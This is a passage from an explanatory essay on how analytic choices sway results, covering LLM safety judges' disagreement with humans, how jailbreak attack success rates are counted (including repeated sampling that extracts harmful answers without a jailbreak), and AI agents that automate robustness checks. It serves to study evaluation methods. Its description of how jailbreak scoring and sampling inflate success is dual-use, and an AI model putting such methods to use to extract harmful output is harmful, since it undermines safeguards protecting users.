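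The network's next exercise tested AI agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. An evaluator therefore can't apply one standard correction, because even its direction depends on the judge and the setting.

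### Judges that keep their own definition of harm

Evaluators often write their safety policy into the judge's instructions and assume the judge will apply it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 13 judges, mainly by asking them to classify users' requests rather than models' answers. Leaving out the safety definition changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

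They then changed the definition. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter one counted every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a question about where to find help. On 779 requests and their answers in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%.

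The judges could follow unfamiliar rules on topics unrelated to safety. When a policy defined only ball sports as unsafe, most judges classified every sports item correctly. They also adapted more than twice as well to the altered safety rules when Alloula and colleagues called the categories "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety. The most likely explanation is that training has given the judges a fixed idea of what "unsafe" means, which a new definition does little to change.

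Taken with Zhang's results, this is the most damaging evidence about judges. Their verdicts changed a lot when only the phrasing changed, but too little when the definition did. The invented developer had a strict and a broad reading of harm, and might naturally compare them by giving a judge each definition in turn. If the judge mostly applied its own definition both times, the two harmful rates would be close, and the team would conclude that the choice of reading hardly mattered without having tested it.

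### Noise before the scoring begins

In a paper first circulated in 2025, Beyer and colleagues argue that noise enters a safety evaluation at three stages, of which scoring is only the last. The first is the set of test items. Common sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, which is too wide to distinguish many competing methods.

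Results also depend on the software that runs the attack. Beyer and colleagues tested one automated attack, GCG, on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, varying details such as the template that formats a conversation and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% among reasonable setups that kept a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and was 47% without one.

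For the scoring stage, they compared HarmBench's judge with StrongREJECT on 5.27 million answers. The gap between the attack success rates from the two judges varied by up to 25% across attacks and up to 24% across models, even among four models built from the same base model, Mistral 7B. This weakens the case for relative limits such as AILuminate's, which cancel out a judge's strictness only if the judge is about equally strict with the tested system and the reference system.

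Beyer and colleagues also present the case against their own position. They argue that small test sets make research cheap and can still reveal large effects, that no set of rules will capture every harmful sentence, and that image generation advanced quickly despite flawed metrics. These points are a fair defense of the research field, where researchers can check many noisy studies against one another and correct errors over several years. They are less useful to a developer who has one measured rate of harmful responses and must decide whether to release a model.

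### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

Mislabeled answers matter most when they change a conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using data from social science, not safety evaluations. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, then use the labels to test hypotheses, such as whether UK Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labeling tasks from published studies with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and again with human labels.

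A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant effect where the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. The average error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These errors occurred with ordinary models and prompts, without anyone searching for a particular result.

Where human labels showed no effect, a researcher who searched could find at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a significant effect for 94.4% of hypotheses. Where the labels did show an effect, some combination reversed it in 68.3% of cases. When the choice was limited to the seven best models, a false positive was still possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no effect. Today's models are stronger than the ones in this experiment and probably make fewer errors, but the gains from scale were already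 shrinking. Going from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one reduced the error rate only from 36.6% to 31.6%.

Baumann and colleagues measured broad features of prompts, namely whether a prompt included examples and how detailed it was. These accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain, which seems to contradict Zhang's finding that wording alone moved a harmful rate by 20 points. However, broad features made little difference in Zhang's experiment either. The large effects came from particular phrasings that fit no obvious category. Similarly, the catalogued choices of the immigration teams explained very little of the spread in their estimates. A checklist of prompt features would probably miss most of the variation in both prompt studies.

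Errors were most common near the significance threshold, where the false-positive rate approached 70%. Errors may also be most common near a release limit, though that is an inference from social science.

### How much better practice can remove

One reply is that evaluators can avoid much of this dependence on unreported choices by publishing their scoring code, using several judges and checking answers by hand. The best evidence on shared code is the first joint test by the government institutes, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024). Institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The model's accuracy was 89.9% in Singapore's test,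 while its final accuracy was 94.8% in the UK's test and 96.4% in the US test.

The institutes then exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the gap between the highest and lowest results shrank by about three-quarters, from 6.5 points to 1.6. This is probably close to the most that sharing code can achieve, since a math problem has one correct answer and anyone can recognize a parsing error. In a safety evaluation, others can use the judge's published instructions to reproduce a harmful rate of 13%, but they can't tell from those instructions whether 37% would have been more accurate.

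On a reading-comprehension test in the same exercise, the institutes deliberately used different prompts, and their scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The scores differed because the institutes made different choices about how hard to work at getting the best from the model, not because of a bug. The institutes found it more informative to report the range.

Using several judges shows where they disagree. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which found only moderate correlations between safety judges, reports its results under more than one for this reason. Averaging judges' scores is less useful for finding the right answer, because it cancels only the errors they don't share. In Schwinn and colleagues' audit, even the average of several judges' scores did not clearly track human ratings. When all the other judges got an answer wrong, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time. Keeping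 only the 41 requests out of 100 that judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%, but this still left nearly a third of verdicts wrong and dropped the harms that are hardest to recognize.

Human labels help more, according to Baumann and colleagues' experiment. Replacing the models' labels with 1,000 human ones reduced the overall error rate to about 20%, compared with 31–50% for models alone. With only 100 human labels, false positives fell to around 10%, compared with 30% or more when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. The remaining errors came largely from having fewer texts, which makes real effects easier to miss. Statistical corrections that combine both kinds of label brought false positives down to about the intended 5%, but they raised the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points, and in a safety evaluation a missed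 effect could be a real danger.

Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new attack or defense check about 100 verdicts by hand. A sample of that size estimates a judge's accuracy to within about ten percentage points. That is enough to identify a judge that does no better than chance, but too imprecise to distinguish a harmful response rate of 9% from one of 11%.

The hypothetical developer has only 200 answers, so people could read them all without a judge, but they would still disagree about some. In the joint test of agents, Seah and colleagues saw annotators reach different verdicts on the same record of an agent's actions. Some annotators marked unclear cases as "not applicable", while others forced a pass or a fail. Clearer guidelines can reduce such disagreements, but the developer would have to choose between the strict and the broad reading of harm before writing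 them.

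## The view that clear questions and valid measures matter more than many specifications

Two developers who adopt the strict and broad readings of harm are measuring different things, so their harmful rates can differ even if neither makes a mistake. Some methodologists think analysts' results vary mainly because the question was vague, as in this example, or because some of the analyses were wrong, and that running more specifications fixes neither problem. They would first state the estimand, the exact quantity the analysis should estimate, and then find a valid way to measure it.

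### Four questions in the red-card data

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl made this argument in 2021 about the red-card experiment. When they read the teams' reports, they found at least four interpretations of the question. Some teams compared how often dark-skinned and light-skinned players get red cards. Most tried to measure racial bias, the difference that remains between players who are alike in everything else that affects red cards. Others looked for whatever best predicted red cards and checked whether skin tone was among the predictors. Still others deliberately tried unorthodox methods to widen the range of findings.

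The first two questions can have different correct answers. In an invented example, referees treat everyone alike, and defenders get 6 red cards per 1,000 games while attackers get 3. If 60% of dark-skinned players and 40% of light-skinned players are defenders, dark-skinned players average 4.8 red cards per 1,000 games and light-skinned players 4.2. An analyst who doesn't adjust for position gets an odds ratio of about 1.14, and one who does gets 1.00. Both are right, because dark-skinned players get more red cards and the referees are not biased. Reporting that half of the specifications show an effect would answer neither question.

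To test their explanation, Auspurg and Brüderl fixed the question as racial bias and ran every combination of the control variables and codings they considered reasonable, 486 models in all. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but the standard deviation was 0.06, compared with the teams' 0.45, and every estimate was above 1. They also identified ten teams that had clearly studied racial bias, whose estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10.

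Silberzahn and colleagues counted 21 different combinations of control variables among their 29 teams. Auspurg and Brüderl did not accept all of them as equally good, and they excluded some analyses as mistakes. For example, adjusting for goals scored distorts the estimate, because a player who gets a red card misses the rest of that game and at least the next one, which leaves less time to score.

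The reanalysis is weaker support for their explanation than the drop in standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.06 suggests. Two teams, with odds ratios of 2.88 and 2.93, account for most of the 0.45, and a rough calculation puts the standard deviation of the other 27 at 0.15 to 0.2. Some of the 486 models have no control variables and so answer the simpler question about how often players get red cards, but their results also fell within the narrow range. Confusion between the first two questions therefore can't explain much of the spread in this data set. Unusual methods and plain errors probably explain more. The significance tests also still disagreed when the question was clear, with 68% of the models giving a significant result, almost the same share as among the original teams.

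Auspurg and Brüderl also warn that consistent results can be wrong. For example, the data did not include each player's minutes on the field. In a typical model, an unmeasured factor would need a correlation of only about 0.1 with skin tone and 0.05 with red cards to make the effect insignificant, and they think such factors probably exist. Comparing the 486 models could not reveal this problem, because all of them lacked the same variables.

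### Does a precise question make analysts agree?

Engzell made a similar objection to the immigration experiment, in which teams could choose among six measures of support for social policy and at least two measures of immigration. Breznau and Rinke agree that researchers should define their hypotheses and estimands more carefully. But they reply that the teams' results still varied widely after adjusting for the measures each team used, and that nobody yet has evidence on whether more precise questions would greatly reduce the variation.

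A later experiment asked analysts a clearer question, whether marital status influences the incidence of cardiovascular disease. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, point out that at least one group still didn't read it as a causal question. Analyses of a single point in time suggested that people who had never married had a lower risk, while analyses that followed people over time suggested a higher one. This may be because never-married men are more likely to die after a heart attack or stroke, and those who have died are missing from data collected at a single point in time. The choice of control variables, which some analysts justified with causal diagrams and others by gut feeling, made little difference.

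This result supports the estimand view, since one decision about what to measure mattered more than many decisions about how to adjust for other variables. Kowall and colleagues, who ran the experiment, add in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2025) that "marriage" could mean the event of getting married or the accumulated effect of years of married life, which data from a single point in time can't measure.

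The hundred reanalyzed studies are harder to reconcile with this view, because Aczel and colleagues specified both the claim and the published figure for comparison, and most effect sizes still fell outside the narrow tolerance. The study doesn't refute the view, since a claim and a target figure don't fully specify an estimand. But it suggests that analysts can still differ a lot when a question is about as precise as those in published research usually are.

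### When attack success rates are comparable

Those experiments come from social science. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (January 2026), by a team at Microsoft Research, applies the same reasoning to AI safety. It concerns attack success rates, which measure how often a jailbreak gets a model to comply with a harmful request. Researchers compare these rates to decide which model is safer or which attack is stronger. The team argues that such a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions.

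The first condition is conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates must estimate comparable quantities. An evaluator should therefore specify what counts as a harmful answer, which population of requests matters, what the attacker can do, and how to combine repeated attempts. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

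The Microsoft team found a comparison of this kind in a well-known jailbreak study, which reported success rates on one Llama 2 model of 89% for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. The study sampled 392 answers to each request for Generation Exploitation and counted a success if the most harmful-looking one was harmful, but it sampled only one answer per request for GCG. A model that complies with a request 1% of the time has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 independent attempts, so Generation Exploitation would probably have scored higher even if it were no better at each attempt. In a related test on a smaller Llama 2 model, the team submitted each harmful request 50 times at a high randomness setting, without any jailbreak, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of requests. The best jailbreak in the study that supplied those requests had scored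 88%, although with a different judge.

Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they estimate different quantities. A developer worried about a determined attacker needs the rate for many attempts, while one worried about ordinary users may need the rate for a single attempt. A multiverse that included both would show variation unrelated to uncertainty about either rate.

The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately measure its estimand. Poorly chosen test items can violate this condition. One benchmark of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Its political category produced attack success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models, but the Microsoft team judged that only one of the category's ten requests clearly violated OpenAI's policy. Scoring the benchmark with a dozen judges would not fix this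 problem, because the flaw is in the requests.

Judges fail this condition when they make different errors on different models. Let α be a model's true attack success rate, TPR the share of its harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of its harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags. For single attempts, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In the team's example, two models both give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and flags 30% for the second model. An evaluator who knew these figures could recover the true rate for both models, since (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) and (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) both equal 0.5. The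 team therefore recommends measuring a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack, even when the same judge is used for every model.

The Microsoft team also cites a case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, which applies fixed rules to the text, a jailbreak succeeded against Claude Haiku 24% of the time and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. The team reads the reversal as a clear sign of a problem with measurement validity. An analyst could instead treat the two judges as two specifications and report that Haiku is safer in one of them, or average the rates to 44% for Haiku and 38% for Sonnet.

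The formula helps explain why. If a judge has the same TPR and FPR for both models, and catches harmful answers more often than it flags harmless ones, the model with the higher true rate will on average have the higher measured rate. So if two judges rank the models in opposite orders, and not by chance, either at least one judge has different error rates for the two models or the judges are applying different definitions of harm. Adding a third judge won't show which explanation is right, but having people label a sample of each model's answers could.

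Those labels require a definition of harm. The team notes that jailbreak studies seldom give one, and that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning without it. If two definitions are both defensible, judges that apply them correctly may rank the models differently without either being wrong. The hypothetical developer's six specifications would then form two sets of three, one for each definition of harm, and only the differences within a set would be a measurement problem.

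### Why a share of specifications is not a probability

Andrew Gelman, who helped introduce multiverse analysis, now warns against taking it too seriously. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman think it works well for criticizing a study, because it shows that reasonable researchers could have reached other results. They are more doubtful about using it to persuade readers or to answer the research question. If the specifications estimate different quantities, the spread of results reflects uncertainty about which question is being asked as well as uncertainty about its answer.

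They give an example of failed persuasion in which one group ran a specification curve on three data sets about teenagers' well-being and digital technology use, and concluded that any association was small. Another group objected to some of the choices, ran its own curve on the same data and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a February 2026 blog post about the paper, Hullman says there is no reason to expect researchers to agree on a multiverse more easily than on a single analysis.

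Even when every specification has the same estimand, the share of specifications that support a conclusion isn't a probability, because nobody draws them at random. Readers and AI agents easily mistake it for one. Hullman (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a multiverse from one of Hullman's own papers. The agent built it quickly, then summarized it by how often the results were significant, the summary that theorists warn against.

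The share of specifications that support a conclusion can be arbitrary. If three judges score a model and two pass it, 67% of the specifications support release. An analyst then adds two near-copies of the failing judge, perhaps the same judge model with a few words of its instructions changed, and both fail the model too. The share drops to 40%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. Giving the three similar judges one vote between them would restore the 67%, but someone would have to decide how similar judges must be to share a vote.

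Poor options can distort the share in the same way. If one accurate judge fails a model and nine judges that can't recognize the relevant harm pass it, 90% of the specifications favor release. Auspurg raised a related objection to a large multiverse study by the political scientists Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas. According to *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), a notice from Auspurg's department in Munich, unjustified statistical models can vastly overstate uncertainty, and "a few thoughtful models" are a better test of robustness than billions of regressions.

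Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, answer that researchers disagree about which models are justified. Political scientists use several competing measures of democracy, for example, and none is best for every purpose. They add that even among the models Auspurg accepted, more than 65% of the estimates of how union membership relates to social spending were not significant, so a stricter selection did not make that finding robust. The same objection about counting applies to their 65% figure, but they are right that whoever chooses the "thoughtful" models also has analyst degrees of freedom.

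Other summaries don't use counts. Rohrer and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat every result from a justified specification as possible, however rare it is. In the example with the judges, both verdicts are possible before and after the analyst adds the copies, so the summary doesn't change. But a single bad specification can widen the range of possible results. In *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, Prallon (2026) proposes a "robustness radius", which measures how far the estimands of the robustness checks lie from the estimand of the main analysis. It accounts for sampling uncertainty and for the correlation between regressions, which a simple count doesn't. It still depends on which checks the analyst includes.

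### Finding the choice that needs an argument

Defenders of multiverse analysis can accept that its percentages mean little. Ganslmeier and Vlandas mainly want to know which decisions change a result. In the four political science questions they studied, the choice of outcome measure and sample mattered far more than that of control variables, so researchers most need to justify those two choices. In The Loop's *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science* (2025), they say their findings don't imply that nothing is robust.

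Auspurg and Brüderl used their own multiverse in this way. A player's club had the most influence of any variable in the 486 models, and including it lowered the average odds ratio by 0.12. They then explained why club might be better left out. Top clubs may prefer players who avoid red cards, and adjusting for club would then distort the estimate. The multiverse showed them which variable had the most influence, but they needed knowledge of soccer to decide whether to adjust for it.

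The same applies to judge models. The reversal between Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was visible only because the jailbreak study reported results from two judges. With either judge alone, readers would have seen a clear ranking and had little reason to check the labels by hand. In the three-judge example, the useful finding is that the verdict depends on the judge, and the developer can start by reading the answers on which the judges disagree. But if all three judges missed the same kind of harm, they would all pass the model, and only a check against human labels could reveal the error.

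## The view that AI agents can make robustness checks routine

People take a long time to find the analytic choice that needs justifying. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) cites a project whose replication teams spent an average of 13 days of active work reproducing an article and checking its robustness, even though they had the original data and code. Software such as Boba helps researchers build a multiverse and read the results (*Agentic Path Maps*, 2026), but somebody still has to think of the options and defend them.

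AI agents can now do much of the work of a robustness check in hours. Supporters of automated checks argue that cost was the main obstacle to multiverse analysis, and that an independent check could soon accompany almost any empirical claim. The two main methods are agentic multiverse analysis, which lists the defensible options and runs the combinations, and Agentic Bootstrap, which has AI agents analyze the data many times and records everything they try. The evidence on both comes from management research, finance and social science, so any conclusion about safety evaluations is an inference.

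### Listing the forks

Agentic multiverse analysis starts from a published paper and the data and code that its authors shared. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao split the work so that no agent checks its own output. One agent first writes down the paper's main claim and the numbers to reproduce, and a person reviews that file. The run then has five main steps:

1. A reproduction agent recomputes the published estimate. If it fails, the run stops.
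2. A brainstorming agent lists the decisions a competent researcher would face and all the plausible options for each, including options it suspects are wrong. Every option must use data that the authors really supplied.
3. A validation agent rates each option valid, questionable or invalid, using the three conditions that Simonsohn and colleagues set for a specification curve. It holds the authors' own choices to the same standard. It then picks the four to eight decisions that seem to matter most, combines their options into a grid of roughly 100 to 250 specifications, and keeps every other decision fixed. It also chooses the significance test before any result from the grid exists.
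4. An implementation agent writes and runs the code for the whole grid. If a combination can't be run, the agent must record a failure and may not substitute something similar.
5. A review agent checks the code against the list of options and recomputes three specifications picked at random. Serious errors send the code back.

Two more agents then compare the results with what the paper says about its most influential choices and write a report.

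Gelman and Loken's remedy is to fix the analytic choices before seeing the results. Step 3 extends this from one analysis to a whole grid. The validation agent can't favor options that give a particular answer, because there are no answers yet. It does know what the paper concluded, though, so it isn't completely blind.

Across ten papers, the review step found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and 41 other major errors. One agent had labeled an invalid procedure as a randomization test. Another had let the real effect leak into a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist. Both errors would have produced plausible numbers. In the later finance study, the review resolved every critical error but left at least one serious finding unresolved in 69 of 324 papers.

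### Three measures of robustness

Sign consistency is the share of valid specifications in the grid whose estimate points in the published direction. The survival rate is the share of valid specifications whose estimate points in that direction and is significant at the 5% level under the test fixed in step 3. Each fork's invalidation rate is the gap between the highest and lowest survival rates among its options.

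The assessed papers are anonymous. Paper A studies how a policy change affected later behavior. Its conclusion survives in 58% of the specifications that use the paper's own definition of the outcome but only 2% of those that use an alternative, so the fork's invalidation rate is 56 percentage points. Anyone relying on the result being significant has to accept the paper's definition.

The same calculation applies to the invented developer's six specifications if "survival" means a harmful rate below the 10% limit. The pass survives in two of the six, or 33%. It survives in two of the three specifications that use the strict reading of harm and in none that use the broad reading, so the invalidation rate for that fork is 67 points. For the unparsed answers the gap is 50 points, because the model passes in half of the specifications when the team drops those answers or counts them as safe,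 and in none when it counts them as harmful. Both forks affect the result, but the developer most needs to defend the strict reading.

Survival is a demanding standard in ordinary research because it requires a significant result every time. If an effect is real but each analysis has only a 30% chance of detecting it, the survival rate will average about 30% even when every specification is sound. A low rate can therefore result from too little data as well as from a fragile conclusion.

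### Ten published studies

Gao and Xiao tested the method on ten non-experimental studies from the archive of a leading management journal. The brainstorming agents proposed 1,857 options, and the validation agents rejected 281 of them and flagged another 624 as questionable. The ten grids contained 1,755 specifications. The median cost per paper was $56, and the median active agent time was 3.2 hours. The agents reproduced every paper's main estimate.

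| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Survival rate | What the check found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Direction holds, effect about half as large |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | Main analysis weak, a second method gives better support |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Direction holds, significance doesn't |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | Result holds |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | Little support |
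| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Most estimates have the opposite sign |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | Result holds |
| F, second analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | Weaker support |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | Direction holds, significance is borderline |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | No estimate is significant under the chosen test |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | Effect probably a quarter to a third as large |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Surviving estimates fail a placebo test |

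Most specifications agreed with the direction of the main result in nine of the ten papers, but most also reached statistical significance in only two.

Paper C shows how far apart the two measures can be. Its treatment varied between large geographic areas, but it calculated standard errors as if smaller units within an area were independent evidence. When the agents calculated them at the level of the treatment, the p-value of the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.150. The median estimate was still about 1.2 times the published one. Most of the drop in the survival rate, to 3%, came from one ruling about standard errors that applied to the whole grid, so the low rate does not mean that nearly every alternative analysis contradicted the paper.

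All 216 estimates in the check of Paper A were positive, which is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than an ordinary robustness section could have provided. But the validation agent rejected the paper's control variables because several of them were measured after the policy took effect and two of them jumped at the policy date. Without those controls, the median estimate was half the published size.

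The agents also tested Paper A's whole set of estimates at once by pretending that the policy had started on each of 172 other dates. The real date gave significantly higher estimates, with a p-value of 0.035. Under the range of false dates that the agents had originally used, the p-value was 0.09. The range was changed during code review because many of the original false dates were so close to the real one that they contaminated the comparison. That is a good reason, but the change was still an analytic choice, made within the robustness check, that altered a conclusion. Fixing the type of test in advance had not settled which false dates to use.

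Paper E had a more basic problem. It studies a policy that different places adopted at different times, and it partly compares late adopters with early ones. Early adopters are a poor baseline if the policy is still changing their outcomes. The published estimate came entirely from these comparisons. Once the agents removed them, 24 of 108 estimates had the published sign, and none of those was significant. The published specification isn't among the 108, so the verdict depends on treating such comparisons as invalid, which recent work in econometrics supports.

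The survival rate can also make a conclusion look stronger than it is. Paper J's conclusion survived in 91 of 192 specifications, which looks respectable by itself. However, 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" on outcomes measured before the treatment. Something other than the treatment was probably producing the result in those 90, and a count of significant estimates could not reveal it.

Perhaps the most useful finding is that in five of the ten papers, an explicit assurance of robustness failed on the paper's own data. One paper stated that calculating standard errors at the level of the treatment doesn't change the results, but every main estimate lost significance when the agents did it. Paper E stated that its results were similar without a certain group of treated units, but the agents found that the estimate fell to about zero. Paper A's assurance about its outcome definition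 also failed. The other two cases involved diagnostic checks that looked much worse when the agents recomputed them. An agent can check whether such an assurance holds without deciding which analysis is best, because the authors have already specified the check. By contrast, when authors had explained why they made a choice, the assessment often supported them.

These results show what the method can find, but they can't be used to estimate how often published research is fragile. Gao and Xiao drew only five of the ten papers at random and chose the others. They also had no papers with known flaws or known true effects, so they couldn't measure how often the method raises false alarms. Reruns with other models produced different verdicts on four of the ten papers.

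### What happened at a larger scale

The finance study applied a similar method to 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, which are events (such as a change in trading rules) that affect some firms but not others. The agents estimated 62,409 specifications. Gao and Xiao loosened the significance threshold to 10% and found that, on average, 25% of a claim's specifications supported it, with a median of 15%. The direction of the effect held in 68% of specifications.

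A claim with no real effect would score about 5% on this measure, since half of the false positives at the 10% level would be in the wrong direction. The 16 papers that had reported no effect averaged 7%. So the typical published claim scored only slightly higher than a claim with no real effect would.

Some of that weakness comes from the reproduction rather than the papers. The agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates, usually because they had to rebuild the data from commercial databases and ended up with a different sample. They succeeded in 83% of cases (15 of 18) where they found the paper's own data or code, compared with 39% of the others. Average support was 41% for the claims they reproduced and 14% for the rest. A developer checking its own safety evaluation already has the stored answers and scoring code, so it should be able to reproduce the results more reliably than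 an outside reviewer who has only a published report.

Support also fell as the analysis moved away from the authors' choices. Among reproduced claims, the conclusion held in 81% of cases under the authors' specification and the agents' significance test. Average support dropped to 64% when one choice changed and to 47% when three or more changed.

A single choice decided the result for 50 of 306 claims (16%), meaning that at least 50% of specifications supported the claim under one option but at most 10% did under another. The most influential choice was most often how to define the outcome. Gao and Xiao shuffled the option labels to see how large a gap between options could arise by chance. The largest gap in a typical paper fell from 23 points to 7, and almost no choice decided the result. Chance could therefore explain an invalidation rate of 5 points, but probably not one of 56.

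Gao and Xiao think a study can be credible without holding in every defensible specification. A true effect can lose significance under analysis choices that add noise, and authors who expect referees to demand perfect robustness may report only the checks that pass. The papers already omitted any mention of 42% of the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the papers' claims.

A study of medical research suggests that agents checking robustness can raise false alarms. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, built an agent that changes one analytic choice at a time and ran it on 20 papers that use a US cancer registry. The agent flagged a potentially major change in 55 of the 579 fully reproduced findings. Experts reviewed ten of these flags and found that in nine, the agent had not shown that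 a defensible alternative would change the conclusion in an important way. The tenth needed more work.

Ten flags is a small sample, and another pipeline could do better. But if most flags are false, the expensive part of a routine check is the expert's time, which isn't included in the $56. Changing one choice at a time also misses conclusions that depend on a combination of choices, as many did in the immigration experiment.

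### Sampling paths with Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues collect specifications from the agents' own work instead of asking for a complete list. Given a data set and a question, a language model writes short descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs and of one neutral researcher. Several independent agents take each role, because an agent's stated belief affects which analyses it tries. Each agent fits ten specifications in each of ten rounds, looking at its earlier results before starting the next round. Software logs all 100 specifications, including those the agent would not have reported. A revising agent repairs problems, a model from a different company reviews each specification, and any with a major methodological error are excluded. The remaining specifications form a reference distribution.

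The m-value of a reported claim is the probability that an analysis path drawn from this distribution would give a claim at least as extreme. Suppose the agents produce 1,000 valid paths and 30 of them give an effect at least as large as the reported one. If the direction of the claim was fixed in advance, the m-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. When the direction was open, Miao and colleagues use a two-sided version:

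m = 2 × min(share of paths at or below the claim, share at or above it).

The same 30 paths then give 0.06, and it would take 15 to give 0.03.

A p-value describes how often new data would give a result this extreme under the same analysis if there were no effect. An m-value instead holds the data fixed and describes how often other analyses would give such a result. A claim can therefore have a p-value of 0.001 and an m-value of 0.03, meaning the evidence is strong under the chosen analysis but few other analyses give a similar result.

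An m-value doesn't establish whether a claim is true. A claim with a small m-value may rest on the best analysis, if few analysts think of it, and a claim with a large one may rest on a flaw that all the sampled paths share. The m-value also has no connection to a decision threshold. Suppose the invented developer reports its lowest harmful rate, 7.0%, and agents choose each of the six specifications equally often. One path in six gives a rate that low, so the one-sided m-value is 0.17. That value doesn't look unusual, even though four of the six specifications would have reversed the release decision.

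### The m-values of human analyses

Miao and colleagues applied the method to the immigration experiment. Sixty agent runs, 20 for each of three roles, produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed review. Producing the whole reference distribution cost about $100. The middle 95% of the agents' effect estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so on this question the choice of analysis affected the estimate more than sampling error did.

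They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human analyses had been random draws from the agents' distribution, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the human ones had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own. One team's estimate was more than 12 standard errors below zero and had an m-value of 0.03.

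Miao and colleagues interpret this excess as consistent with substantial selective reporting. That explanation seems doubtful for this experiment, because its organizers had tried to remove the usual reasons to pick striking results. The human analyses may come from a different distribution than the agents' analyses. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried. The agents' specifications also went through repair and review, while the human ones were compared as reported. A human analysis whose standard errors were too small would land in the tail even if no one had selected it for its result. Because each team contributed about 21 analyses on average, a few teams with unusual methods could also account for much of the excess.

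The result doesn't seem to depend much on which company's model does the sampling. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the distribution with another company's model, the two sets of m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93. The two versions also agreed on whether an m-value was below 0.05 in 93% of cases, but a version that put no m-values below 0.05 would have agreed in 86.5%.

A method from econometrics gets closer to selection itself, at least when the analyst is an AI agent. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, rerun the agent on random subsets of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. If it does so more often on subsets where that analysis looks significant, the reported p-value is too small. Let u be the reported p-value, a₁ the share of reruns that repeat the choice when the subset gives a p-value of u or less, and a₀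 the share that repeat it otherwise. The corrected p-value is

u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀).

If the reported p-value is 0.03 and an agent repeats its choice 40% of the time on favorable subsets and 20% on the others, the corrected value is 0.058, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the results, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays at 0.03.

The correction needs an analyst that can start again with no memory of its first attempt, which rules out the human teams in the immigration experiment. It also assumes that the agent describes its own analysis accurately. An m-value can be calculated for any claim, whoever made it, but it can't distinguish a claim selected for its result from one that is merely unusual.

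### What listing and sampling assume

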